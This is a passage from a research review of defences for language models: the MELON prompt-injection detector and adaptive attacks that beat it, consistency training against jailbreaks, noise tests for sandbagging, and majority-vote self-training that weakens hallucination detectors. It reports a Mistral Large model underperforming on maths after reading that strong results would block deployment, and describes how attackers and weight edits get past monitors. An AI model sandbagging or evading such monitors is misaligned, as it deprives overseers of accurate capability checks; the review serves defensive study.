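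*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) describes several related defences, including PARDEN, which has a model repeat its own output and treats a mismatch as a sign of an attack.

### MELON

An AI agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by sending email or transferring money. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the idea that a hijacked agent follows instructions planted in the web pages or emails it reads, whatever its user asked for. Before each action, MELON runs the agent a second time on the same content, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one to summarize the content and carry out any instructions in it. If the two runs produce nearly the same tool call, MELON stops the agent.

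A hijacked agent may finish the user's task before starting on the attacker's, so MELON stores every tool call from the neutral run and checks new calls against the whole list. It compares only the tool calls because the accompanying text often differs even when the action is the same. When Zhu and colleagues compared the text as well, the success rate of the strongest of their four fixed attacks rose from 0.95% to 17.33%.

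The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 attack cases in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks. Across the four attacks, MELON cut the average attack success rate from 16.06% to 0.24% with GPT-4o, and from 28.50% to 1.27% with Llama-3.3-70B. It also roughly doubled the number of model calls and reduced the share of tasks GPT-4o completed when there was no attack from 80% to 68%.

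MELON raised a false alarm on nine of 97 ordinary tasks, or 9.28%. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that these requests are dangerous anyway, and they may be. But many people would want an agent to work through a to-do list, and MELON can't distinguish a list the user wrote from one an attacker altered.

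The design also can't detect an attack that needs no tool. Of 66 attacks that got past MELON, 73% worked through the agent's text, for instance by persuading the user to buy something expensive.

The paper's title calls the defence "provable". The proof covers a version that uses n different neutral requests and averages the similarity scores. If the average for attacks is expected to be μ and the threshold is θ, the chance of missing an attack is at most

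exp( −2n(μ − θ)² ), provided that μ is above θ

With 100 neutral requests, a μ of 0.7 and a θ of 0.5, the bound is about 0.03%. But μ depends on what the attacker writes, and if the attacker can lower it to 0.3, then by the same inequality the detector will miss the attack at least 99.97% of the time. The certificates for image patches and forged documents assume a limit on what the attacker can change, whereas this one assumes that μ stays above θ.

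### MELON against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, of which only MELON re-runs a model and compares the results. They didn't test SmoothLLM or JailGuard. An automated search that didn't take MELON into account still succeeded in 76% of cases with Llama-3.3-70B, because some of the planted texts happened to cause the harmful action only when the user's real request was present. When the search used full knowledge of MELON, it succeeded in 95%.

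The table compares the search with a fixed attack from AgentDojo, on 80 cases. It also shows how many ordinary tasks the agents completed.

| Model | Fixed attack, no defence | Fixed attack, MELON | Search, no defence | Search, MELON | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, MELON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 0% | 100% | 89% | 74% | 58% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 75% | 71% | 72% | 66% |
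| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 23% | 100% | 95% | 57% | 58% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 0% | 96% | 84% | 73% | 60% |

MELON lowered the search's success rate by only 4 to 12 percentage points. On every model except Llama, it lowered the share of completed tasks by more than that. The search succeeded least often against GPT-5 Mini, but its success rate on that model was nearly as low without MELON.

The attacker in these experiments had up to 800 attempts per case and could see how the agent responded, but didn't need the model's weights. The median number of attempts before the first success was between 13 and 110. Zhu and colleagues had assumed an attacker who can't see the agent's inputs or outputs. Someone planting text on a web page often can't see them, but could practise on their own copy of the agent if they knew roughly how it was set up.

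MELON looked better in the contest with human attackers, who didn't know which defences were running. On the one pair of tasks that tested it, the share of attempts that succeeded fell on five of six models, from 11.1% to 0.4% in the best case, though people still found 69 successful injections. These rates are also noisy. With PromptGuard, an ordinary filter, the success rate rose on five of six models, probably because different people attacked the versions with and without the filter. Still, the contest results are consistent with the static ones, and MELON seems to stop many attackers who aren't targeting it but few who are.

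### Noise tests for hidden ability

Governments and AI companies test models for dangerous abilities before release, which gives a developer, or perhaps the model itself, a reason to make the model seem less capable. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) looks for it by adding random noise to a model's weights. Noise should lower an honest model's score, but it may raise a sandbagging model's score if it disrupts the underperformance before it damages the underlying ability.

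The experiment measured the best score across 100 noise levels, with five random draws at each, divided by the score without noise. Some models were told to answer wrongly, and others were trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. The table gives examples of this ratio for these models and for honest versions of them.

| Model and test | Honest | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
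| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B, school maths | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Mistral-7B, school science | 1.07 | 2.44 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral Large, school maths | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The honest ratios are mostly a little above 1, as expected from taking the best of about 500 noisy runs. A simple classifier that used only the ratio was right 96.2% of the time on models it hadn't been trained on. But the highest honest ratio, 1.14, was close to the lowest sandbagging ratio, 1.18.

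Mistral Large is the most interesting case because nobody told it to underperform. After coming across a note that said it wouldn't be deployed if it did too well at maths, it solved 20 of 30 problems. Two versions of the model with added noise solved all 30, and their written reasoning didn't mention the note.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) later found that adding noise to a model sometimes revealed that it could do better, but that the method was unreliable and couldn't show whether the model was sandbagging or testers had failed to bring out its full ability.

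Neither result comes from an adaptive test. Tice and colleagues' sandbagging models were either prompted to underperform or given ordinary password training, and nobody had tried to make their underperformance withstand noise. A developer who wanted to hide an ability would control the weights, which makes such a developer the most important attacker to consider. Earlier experiments with backdoored and altered models give some reason to doubt that the signal would survive such an attack, but they concern other detectors.

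### Training a model to respond consistently

Consistency can also be a training target. If a model refuses a harmful request but agrees to it inside a piece of role-play, its own refusal can serve as the correct answer for the role-play version. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two ways of doing this. Output-level training teaches the model to write the same response to the manipulated prompt as to the clean one. Activation-level training compares the model's internal vectors h instead, at the final tokens that both prompts share, and minimizes

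E[ ‖h(manipulated prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖² ]

where h₀ comes from the model before training.

Output-level training cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over two sets, the success rate was 5.7% with output-level training and 38.1% with activation-level training. However, the output-trained model answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful, while the activation-trained model answered 88.3%. The jailbreaks included some types that the training had left out, but no attacker adapted to the trained models. The method also depends on the model handling the clean prompt well. If it doesn't, the training can make it consistently unsafe, so Irpan and colleagues used only requests that the model had refused in their clean form.

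Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, added an adaptive attacker, which earlier work lacked. They tested five models that reason in writing before they answer, and trained a separate attacking model against each defended version. The attacker could see the target's responses but not its weights. It succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the undefended models.

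For jailbreaks, activation-level training brought the adaptive attacker's success rate close to zero on three of the five models, and output-level training was less reliable. Prompt injection was harder to stop. On GPT-OSS-20B, at least one of the attacker's eight attempts succeeded on 37.0% of examples with activation-level training and 57.4% with output-level training. Against one set of fixed attacks, the success rates were 29.6% with activation-level training and 4.4% with output-level training, so relying on a static test would have meant choosing the method that was weaker against the adaptive attacker. Neither method was robust on Gemma-4-E4B-it.

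Shah and colleagues suggest that, because of activation-level training, refusal is determined before the model starts reasoning. When they replaced a model's reasoning with text arguing for compliance, models with this training still refused, while those with output-level training often complied.

These are among the better adaptive results for any defence in this section, but they probably overstate the protection. The attackers were small models given a fixed amount of training, and an attacker that rarely succeeds has little to learn from. The injection tests used single questions, not agents with tools. In agent tests, Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in 96% of cases against MetaSecAlign, a model trained by another method to resist injections. Anyone who can edit the weights can also undo much of the training. Subtracting a single direction from one model's internal vectors made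 it comply with most jailbreaks again.

### Whether the training blinds a monitor

SmoothLLM and JailGuard work only if the model responds differently to an attack than to altered copies of it. Successful consistency training removes this difference by making the model refuse every version, which does no harm because the attack has failed. After such training, the two methods remain useful only if the attacks that still succeed tend to fail when altered.

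Suppose that 100 attacks work on a model, and that 90 of them are fragile, meaning they fail when the text is perturbed. A monitor that detects every fragile attack catches 90 and misses ten. Now suppose training stops 85 of the fragile attacks and two of the others. Of the 13 that still work, the monitor catches five and misses eight. Its detection rate has fallen from 90% to 38%, but the system is slightly safer because eight attacks get through instead of ten. Training could instead leave a larger share of fragile attacks, and the detection rate would then rise. Irpan and colleagues and Shah and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded, not how a perturbation monitor performed on the trained models, so the real proportions are unknown.

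Output-level training would also change JailGuard's results on ordinary inputs. Irpan and colleagues think this training may make a model's responses less varied, in which case JailGuard's threshold would need resetting. JailGuard also flags any input whose variants all get refusals, so it would wrongly flag every harmless request that the trained model refuses.

MELON's second run detects an injection only if the agent obeys the planted instructions when it has nothing else to do. A model trained to ignore such instructions might just write the summary in that run. MELON would then have no tool call to match and could miss a better-written injection that still worked in the real run. The closest evidence is from MetaSecAlign, which was trained against injections, though not with consistency training. MELON reduced the search's success rate on it from 96% to 84%, the largest reduction on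 any of the four models, so training against injections doesn't necessarily remove the signal MELON relies on.

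## Training experiments: rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually needs an answer key so that a program can reward a language model for each right answer. Where no key exists, some developers use the majority-vote reward, which increases the same agreement that sampling-based detectors use as evidence of truth. This training can change every weight in the model, so it has far more freedom than an attacker who can only reword a question.

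### The majority-vote reward and a close relative

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, start each training step with 16 maths problems and have the model write 32 solutions to each at temperature 1. A program extracts the final answer from every solution and finds the most common one. The reward for a solution y is then

r(y) = 1 if the answer in y is the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

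The update raises the probability of solutions that scored above the average for their problem and lowers the probability of the rest. The next step draws new solutions from the updated model, so the labels always come from the model's latest votes.

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes even closer to optimizing a detector's score. Its method, EMPO, groups sampled answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and rewards each answer with the share of samples in its group. The paper describes this as minimizing semantic entropy. Without any labels, EMPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of mathematical benchmarks from 30.7% to 48.1%.

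Suppose five of ten samples give one answer, four give another and one gives a third. The majority-vote rewards are 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.5, so the update penalises both minority answers equally. EMPO's rewards are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, with an average of 0.42, so the update penalises the second answer only slightly. Both rewards still favour the leading answer, and both reach their maximum when all samples agree and semantic entropy is zero.

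### What this does to a detector's score

Take a question to which a model gives a wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 40% of the time and some other answer 10% of the time. The entropy is

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.94 nats

and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags it. On another question, the model is right 90% of the time and gives one wrong answer otherwise. The entropy there is 0.33 and the answer passes, so before training the detector tells the two questions apart.

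*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) derives how majority-vote training changes the odds of the most common answer. Many versions of the method include a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the current model. If one round of training with this penalty reached its optimum, it would multiply those odds by e^(1/β). The table uses a factor of 3, chosen only for illustration.

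| Round | First question: wrong answer | First question: right answer | Entropy | Second question: right answer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 0.94 | 90% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 75% | 20% | 0.69 | 96% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 90% | 8% | 0.38 | 99% | 0.07 |
| 3 | 96% | 3% | 0.17 | 99.6% | 0.03 |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

By round 2, the wrong answer's entropy is below the old threshold. With enough samples, the defender could lower the threshold to 0.2 and still separate the questions. By round 3, there is about a 70% chance that all ten samples give the wrong answer, which makes their entropy exactly zero. In the limit, no threshold or number of samples will help, for the reason given in the section on mathematical limits.

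The calculation assumes that the same answer wins every vote, which may not hold near a tie. In 32 samples from the first question, the right answer would outnumber the wrong one about a quarter of the time, so a few early wins for the right answer could push training toward it. An actual training step also moves the model only part of the way to the optimum.

### Early gains, then the same answer to everything

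Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems it hadn't trained on. At its best, majority-vote training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy. On two of the training sets, MATH and a collection of past competition problems, it matched the peak accuracy reached by training on true labels.

On DAPO, however, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy rose about as fast as it did with true labels, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. Accuracy with true labels kept improving. The reward jumped when accuracy fell. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with a string of incoherent tokens followed by the final answer 1.

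Shafayat and colleagues explain this by noting that no solution can earn more than 1, and a model that always gives the same answer earns 1 every time. A model that solved every problem would also earn 1 every time, as would one that always repeated its own initial majority answer to each problem, right or wrong. Because all three earn the same reward, training tends towards whichever is easiest to reach, which on hard problems may be the constant answer.

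A detector that compared final answers would give all three models a perfect score. The constant answer would still be easy to notice by looking at the answers to two different problems, and the random tokens would probably give the text a suspicious perplexity score. A model that has become certain of a different plausible wrong answer for each problem would show neither sign. That makes it more dangerous for someone relying on a detector, even though the constant answer reduces accuracy more.

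Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the fall in accuracy. One was to stop training early, using true labels for 1% of the problems to find the peak. Another was to train on fixed majority votes from the original model. They also trained only on the easiest third of the problems, and accuracy then held up through three passes over the data. It isn't clear that any of these would help a detector. Fixed votes still teach the model to repeat the original model's mistakes, and on the easy problems the average reward settled at about 0.9, so agreement was already high.

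Training directly on a small test set of 30 competition problems left the model with a single answer to nearly every problem, but accuracy didn't collapse. Although the run was a success judged by accuracy, a consistency detector would have had almost no disagreement between answers left to measure.

### Sharpening and its limits

He and colleagues call the general effect sharpening, because training concentrates the model's probability on whatever it already preferred. They prove that the majority answer's probability converges to 1 if that answer keeps winning the vote and each update makes it more likely. If every question behaved this way, the accuracy of a single answer would rise to that of the original model's majority vote and stop there. This accounts for the early gains, because a majority vote is usually more accurate than a single answer.

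They then trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards that use no labels. Performance deteriorated slowly with majority voting and with a reward for confident token predictions. Rewarding the total probability of the solution led to ever shorter solutions, and two rewards for low token entropy led to repetitive output. Tuning the settings changed when accuracy fell but almost never prevented the fall. Even with the most stable settings they found, majority-vote training failed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes over the problems.

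All runs lasted 600 steps. Training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, but when the model trained on 512 or more, the reward rose while accuracy fell. The results for 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds.

"Stable" here describes accuracy on benchmarks, which may be a poor guide to how well a detector would work. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was initially wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 training steps, the majority answer was still wrong on all 32, while agreement among the samples kept rising towards its maximum. Accuracy on other problems improved, but a consistency detector would have passed the wrong answers on the training problems.

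In a related experiment, they trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, with a reward for low entropy. Only three of the model's most probable answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. In the other 22 cases, training just made the model more certain.

Results also vary with the starting model. With majority voting on DAPO, almost none of the rewards given to the base version of Llama-3.1-8B matched the true labels by step 40. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached the same point after about 200 steps, while for a version of Qwen already trained on written reasoning, more than 80% of rewards still matched at the end. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that majority voting improved only the Qwen models specialized in mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B improved temporarily on science questions, but after 500 steps it converged towards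 a single output. Llama-3.2-3B improved under majority voting only after training on worked reasoning, and it improved most if it had also been trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

### Why wrong votes can cancel out

Training corrects some wrong majorities, which would not happen if it only sharpened each problem separately. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that problems are not sharpened one at a time, because each update sums the gradients from a whole batch and applies the result to weights that all the problems share. At batch sizes of 64 to 128, nearly all of the change in the model's output on a problem came from the other problems in the batch, and less than 1% came from the problem's own gradient.

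What matters, then, is how the errors add up. If B gradients have typical length s and an average pairwise cosine of ρ, the length of their sum is given by

‖sum‖² = B s² ( 1 + (B − 1) ρ )

The sum of 256 gradients is 16 times as long as a typical gradient when they have no direction in common (ρ = 0), and 41 times as long when ρ is 0.022. Wilson and colleagues measured a ρ of about 0.022 for true-label gradients on problems where Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was already right, and about 0.007 where it was wrong. For the errors that majority voting introduced, ρ was 0.0004 or less, about what a random reward would give. In a large batch, the shared signal therefore adds up to more than the errors.

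They compared the majority-vote update with the true-label update on five models. After correction for sampling noise, the cosine between the two was between 0.997 and 1.013, where 1 means the same direction and values above 1 come from estimation error. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. The majority-vote update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

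To find out when this breaks down, they corrupted the true labels for the same set of answers in two ways. The first method flipped labels at random. The second flipped the same number by a single rule, marking the longest right answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right. The table gives the cosine similarity between each resulting update and the true-label update.

| Share of labels flipped | At random | By a common rule |
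|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

At 30%, the rule pointed the update slightly away from the truth, while the random flips did not worsen its direction. Majority voting should therefore work where a model's mistakes are unrelated, and fail where they share a cause, such as a widespread misconception.

A 20-step run provides good evidence that early majority-vote training improves a model's ability to solve problems. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 difficult test problems. After training, it was right on 13 of them, although the model never trained on those problems. Chance variation between samples would produce about a third as many corrections.

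The results are much less reassuring for a detector. Over the same run, the average majority-vote reward rose from 9 to 15 percentage points above accuracy, while with true labels the gap stayed at 9 to 10 points. Agreement therefore rose faster than correctness, even though each update was in the right direction. On the MATH-500 test set, the accuracy of a single answer rose by 24 points and the accuracy of a 64-sample majority by less than 3, so most of the gain came from samples moving towards an existing majority. Training with true labels raised majority accuracy by about 10 points.

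Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, and only briefly. The errors built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would over the nine steps in which they were tracked. The entropy of the majority-vote run also rose sharply after step 15, a stage they didn't analyse.

### How errors come to share a direction

Longer runs suggest that the errors eventually stop cancelling out. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on majority votes. Accuracy rose at first, then dropped steeply. Training was stable when they removed the problems with wrong votes and kept everything else the same, so the wrong votes caused the damage. The share of correct votes started falling some time before accuracy did. A developer could use that decline as an early warning, but would need true labels for some of the problems to detect it.

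Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation of how this could happen and why it takes many problems. In this simplified model, every problem has two possible answers, and z is the log-odds of one over the other. Majority voting pushes each problem with a force F(z) towards the answer it already favours. Because the problems share weights, each also feels the average push on all the others:

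change in z = η ( F(z)/N + λ² · average of F )

Here η is the learning rate, N is the number of problems, and λ measures how strongly the shared weights affect each answer. With more problems, training returns to each one less often, so the model takes longer to settle on a separate answer for each, but the effect of the shared weights doesn't weaken. While most problems are undecided (the leading answer has a probability below about 79%), a small accidental tilt towards one answer grows. If it grows for long enough, it outweighs the model's preferences on individual problems, and the model ends up giving the same answer to every problem.

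This gives a critical number of problems,

N_c ≈ 2.6 / (λ² G)

where G is larger for models that are less certain at the start. In simulations with λ = 0.1, the threshold was about 536 problems, and doubling λ lowered it by a factor of more than four. The pattern resembles the one He and colleagues found between 128 and 512 problems, but the agreement in size is a coincidence of the chosen λ, which nobody has measured for a large language model.

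Ding also trained a small Transformer to identify which of two groups of digits had the larger sum. A design that removed the shared direction never collapsed, and restoring the direction brought the collapse back. Predictions of collapse made from the network before training were correct in 71% of cases, and most of the errors underestimated collapse.

Ding thus agrees with Wilson and colleagues that the outcome depends on whether the errors pull in a common direction, but they consider different lengths of training. Wilson and colleagues measured a language model over its first 20 updates and found hardly any common direction. In Ding's account, a common direction can grow from almost nothing over a long run.

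As one attempted remedy, Ding added a reward for balance between the two answers across the whole batch. The network stopped giving the same answer every time, but its accuracy still fell to chance. It became confident in a balanced set of answers that followed some internal pattern unrelated to the task. Watching only for constant answers would miss this failure.

### Rewarding variety as well

An obvious way to protect a detector is to keep the answers from becoming unanimous. EMPO partly does this by skipping questions whose entropy is already very low. It also skips questions with very high entropy. Zhang and colleagues added these limits partly because they expected a model might otherwise become confident in frequent wrong answers.

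*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) calculates how strong such a measure has to be. Suppose training adds a bonus for rare answers, equal to c times the negative logarithm of an answer's share of the samples. If seven of eight samples agree, each of the seven gets 1 for matching the majority plus a bonus of 0.13c, and the eighth gets 2.08c. The eighth earns more only if c is above 1/ln 7, or about 0.51. If c is smaller, the majority answer keeps growing until it is the only one left.

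They tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 128 problems, chosen so that the most common answer was wrong on half of them at the start. Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the initially undecided problems ended with one answer in at least 95% of the samples. Since only 48% of all sampled answers were right by then, many of these near-unanimous answers were probably wrong. With c at 0.6, at most 2% of the undecided problems ended that way. They had to add the bonus before a routine step that rescales the rewards, because adding it afterwards did almost nothing.

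The variety came with lower accuracy on single answers, which were right 36.5% of the time with the bonus and 48.1% without it, compared with 35.4% before training. But at least one of 32 samples was right on 71.0% of problems with the bonus and 56.1% without it, so the bonus would help a system that could check the candidates.

Hwang and Hwang also prove that a measure of this kind can't turn a wrong majority into a right one. If the training treats all answers to a question alike, regardless of their content, it preserves the order of their probabilities. An answer that starts at 50% stays ahead of one that starts at 40%, however large the bonus is. The proof considers only a single question, so it doesn't conflict with the 13 majorities that Wilson and colleagues saw corrected, because those corrections came through the weights that questions share.

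A detector needs varied answers, but variety alone isn't enough. With the bonus, the most common answer to a problem made up only 56% to 67% of the samples on average, so the old threshold would flag far too many answers. Even with a higher threshold, the detector would work only if wrong answers still varied more than right ones, and the bonus rewards rare answers whether or not they are right.

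### Forecasters adjusted to be consistent

Research on forecasting tests whether a score that correlates with accuracy still does so after a model is optimized for it. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked language models for the probabilities of logically related events. If a model gives a 50% chance that a candidate will win and a 60% chance that the candidate won't, the forecasts add up to 110%, so someone could make a guaranteed profit by betting against both. The size of that profit measures the inconsistency. Among the forecasters they tested, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate, and for some of the ten logical checks the correlation was above 0.9.

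They then built a forecaster that corrects its own inconsistencies. It generates related questions, finds the bets that would guarantee a profit, and adjusts the forecasts so that no such bets remain. In the example, it would change 50% and 60% to about 45% and 55%. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks that the procedure targeted, but not on other checks, and they didn't become more accurate.

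The example shows why. If the candidate's real chance of winning is 90%, then 45% and 55% are perfectly consistent but about as far from the truth as 50% and 60% were. Good forecasters are consistent because they know things, and making a forecaster consistent doesn't give it that knowledge. Paleka and colleagues adjusted the model's forecasts, not its weights, so the result isn't direct evidence about training. It does show that a strong correlation between consistency and accuracy in unmodified models is a poor guide to what happens once someone optimizes the consistency score.

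### The measurement nobody has made

No published study seems to have run a hallucination detector on a model before and after majority-vote training. The experiments measured agreement and accuracy, usually averaged over many problems, but a detector's performance depends on whether agreement is still higher on the questions the model gets right. Rahman and colleagues came fairly close when they grouped responses by meaning and tracked the entropy of the groups during training, but their runs used true labels and they didn't use the entropy to find errors.

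The indirect evidence suggests that detectors would catch fewer errors after this training. Agreement grew faster than accuracy in the run by Wilson and colleagues, and on the 32 problems chosen by He and colleagues it approached its maximum while the majority answer to each problem was wrong. Training against other kinds of monitor has also sometimes taught models to pass the monitor without improving the behaviour it was meant to check. The size of the loss in detection is unknown. It could be small after a short run, when few questions get unanimous answers and a new threshold would still recover most of the detections.

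It is also unclear how far the effect would spread beyond the training questions. Nearly all of these experiments used mathematics or science problems with short answers, whereas hallucination detectors mostly deal with facts. The constant answers in the DAPO run appeared on every kind of problem tested, but all of those problems were mathematical. A model might become falsely certain about algebra and still give varied answers about a drug it knows little about. Finding out would require training a model on one subject and testing the detector on another, both at the original threshold and at a new one set on the trained model.

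*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) takes the opposite approach, fine-tuning for diversity to help detectors that rely on uncertainty. This variety helps only where the model is likely to be wrong, because varied answers to questions it could answer correctly would cause more false alarms.

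## Measurements of ordinarily trained models: when answers agree whether right or wrong

Ordinary training can make a model's answers more uniform, even though few developers reward a model for agreeing with itself. After pretraining on raw text, a model usually goes through instruction tuning, where it learns to imitate good example answers. Many models then go through preference tuning, which trains them to favour answers that people or another model preferred, and some also go through reinforcement learning on problems with known answers.

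### Ten answers in one cluster

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers from Qwen3-14B to each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one cluster. Cluster entropy is zero for all of these questions, so a detector that relies on it has an AUROC of 0.500 on them by definition. Token entropy, which averages the model's uncertainty about each next token in a single pass, had an AUROC of 0.603 on the same questions. The gap was smaller over all 790 questions, with an AUROC of 0.548 for cluster entropy and 0.599 for token entropy.

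The 40% depends heavily on how one decides that two answers are the same. Liu's main method breaks each answer into pairs of neighbouring characters and divides the number of pairs two answers share by the number found in either. This compares spelling, not meaning. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1934" score 0.92 out of 1, so the method would treat them as one answer. Other methods gave very different results:

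| How answers are grouped | Questions | Share with one cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of vectors that represent meaning | 790 | 79% |
| Shared character pairs | 790 | 40% |
| Shared character pairs | first 200 | 28.5% |
| Mutual entailment, as in semantic entropy | first 200 | 6–9% |

Entailment can make the opposite error and separate answers that differ only in detail. The true share could be almost anywhere in this range. Liu's figures for other thresholds don't narrow it, because the reported share with one cluster rises from 28% to 55% as the similarity threshold goes from 0.3 to 0.5. A stricter threshold can only split clusters, so this share should fall or stay the same.

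With entailment-based clustering, semantic entropy still scored only 0.50 to 0.51 on the 200 questions, even though most of them had several clusters. So identical answers can't be the whole reason it failed. The share of questions with one cluster also depended on answer length. It fell from 32% to 8% on a sample of 50 questions when Liu raised the limit from the main experiment's 40 tokens to 200.

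### Which stage of training is responsible

Liu also compared models at different stages of training, using the character-pair method on the first 200 questions. The table gives the share of questions with one cluster, and the average number of clusters in brackets.

| Model | Pretrained only | Instruction-tuned | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0% (9.3) | not published | 28.5% (3.6) |
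| Mistral-7B, trained into Zephyr | 0.0% (9.3) | 1.5% (8.6) | 4.0% (8.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained into Tulu 3 | 0.0% (9.5) | 0.0% (9.0) | 0.5% (9.3) |

The comparison for Qwen is good evidence that something after pretraining made the answers much more alike. Liu attributes most of the effect to preference tuning, but the evidence is weak. In the Zephyr series, the increase from 1.5% to 4.0% is a difference of five questions, and the average number of clusters fell about as much during instruction tuning as during preference tuning. In the Tulu series, the last stages slightly increased the number of clusters. Qwen shows by far the largest effect, but its developers haven't released the intermediate model needed to tell which stage caused it.

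Liu also argues that preference tuning suppresses differences between answers more than it suppresses uncertainty about single tokens, which would explain why token entropy still works. The averages for the Zephyr series suggest the opposite, since token entropy fell by 34% from the pretrained model to the final one and cluster entropy fell by 13%.

### Reinforcement learning with an answer key

Rewarding a model for right answers, rather than for agreement, may still weaken a consistency-based detector, because it can make the model more consistent where it is wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) used this kind of reward to train two small Qwen models on 7,500 maths problems with known answers, and compared 256 responses to each problem before and after training. The smaller model's success rate rose by 36.6 percentage points on training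 problems it had originally solved in 65 to 128 of 256 attempts, but by only 0.5 points on those it had never solved. The entropy of its responses fell across the difficulty levels, so it became more consistent even on problems it still almost always got wrong.

As with the majority-vote reward, the model learns from differences in reward between several responses to the same problem. With eight responses, for example, a problem that the model solves in two of 256 attempts has a 94% chance of receiving only wrong answers, and then it has no effect on the update. For a problem solved in 100 of 256 attempts, that chance is only 2%. Easier problems therefore determine nearly all of the training, which also affects the model's answers to harder problems because both depend on the same weights.

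*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) offers an explanation of how an update on one problem can increase certainty on another. A model turns each context into a vector before computing the probabilities of the next token. Part of the effect that one training example has on another context is proportional to the inner product of their vectors. If this product is positive, rewarding a token in one context also raises that token more than any other in the second context, even if the contexts are unrelated. The rewarded tokens come from the model's own samples, so they tend to be ones to which it already gave high probability. In two models of about 3 billion parameters, the average cosine between these vectors was 0.61 and 0.66, so the product is usually positive. The proof covers only this part of the update, and the rest can depend on differences between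 contexts.

### Confident errors about known facts

A model can also be consistently wrong on a question it can answer correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected trivia questions that a model had answered correctly six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. They then put a short introduction before each question. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students are preparing for a test, and the text contains a few spelling mistakes. With these introductions, the model answered some of the questions incorrectly.

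The researchers measured how certain the model was of these wrong answers, using semantic entropy and two scores based on token probabilities. They chose the threshold for each measure that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a set with equal numbers of both. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. A detector limited to 5% false alarms would probably miss more of them, because many right answers also had low certainty.

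Instruction tuning made the problem worse. About 20% of the pretrained Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. After instruction tuning, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. The confident errors also tended to occur on the same questions under both introductions. For the instruction-tuned Gemma model on one set of trivia questions, the two groups of confident errors overlapped by 27%, compared with 8% for random groups of errors of the same size. Chance variation between samples therefore doesn't explain the confident errors.

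In the follow-up *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found such errors in 9% to 43% of cases. To test whether the models really knew the answers, they adjusted the models' internal vectors during generation. This removed up to 22% of the errors on facts the models seemed to know, and less than 8% of the other errors. A probe trained specifically on confident errors outperformed general methods by 1% to 5%.

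Asking the question again without the introduction might easily expose these errors, because the models had answered that version correctly. Rewording the question but keeping the introduction might not expose them.

### Later errors in a long answer

In a long answer, one false claim can lead to others. If a model writes the wrong university in a biography, it may then add a made-up teacher and thesis to match. If a detector keeps the earlier text and resamples those later claims, the samples may agree because they all build on the same mistake.

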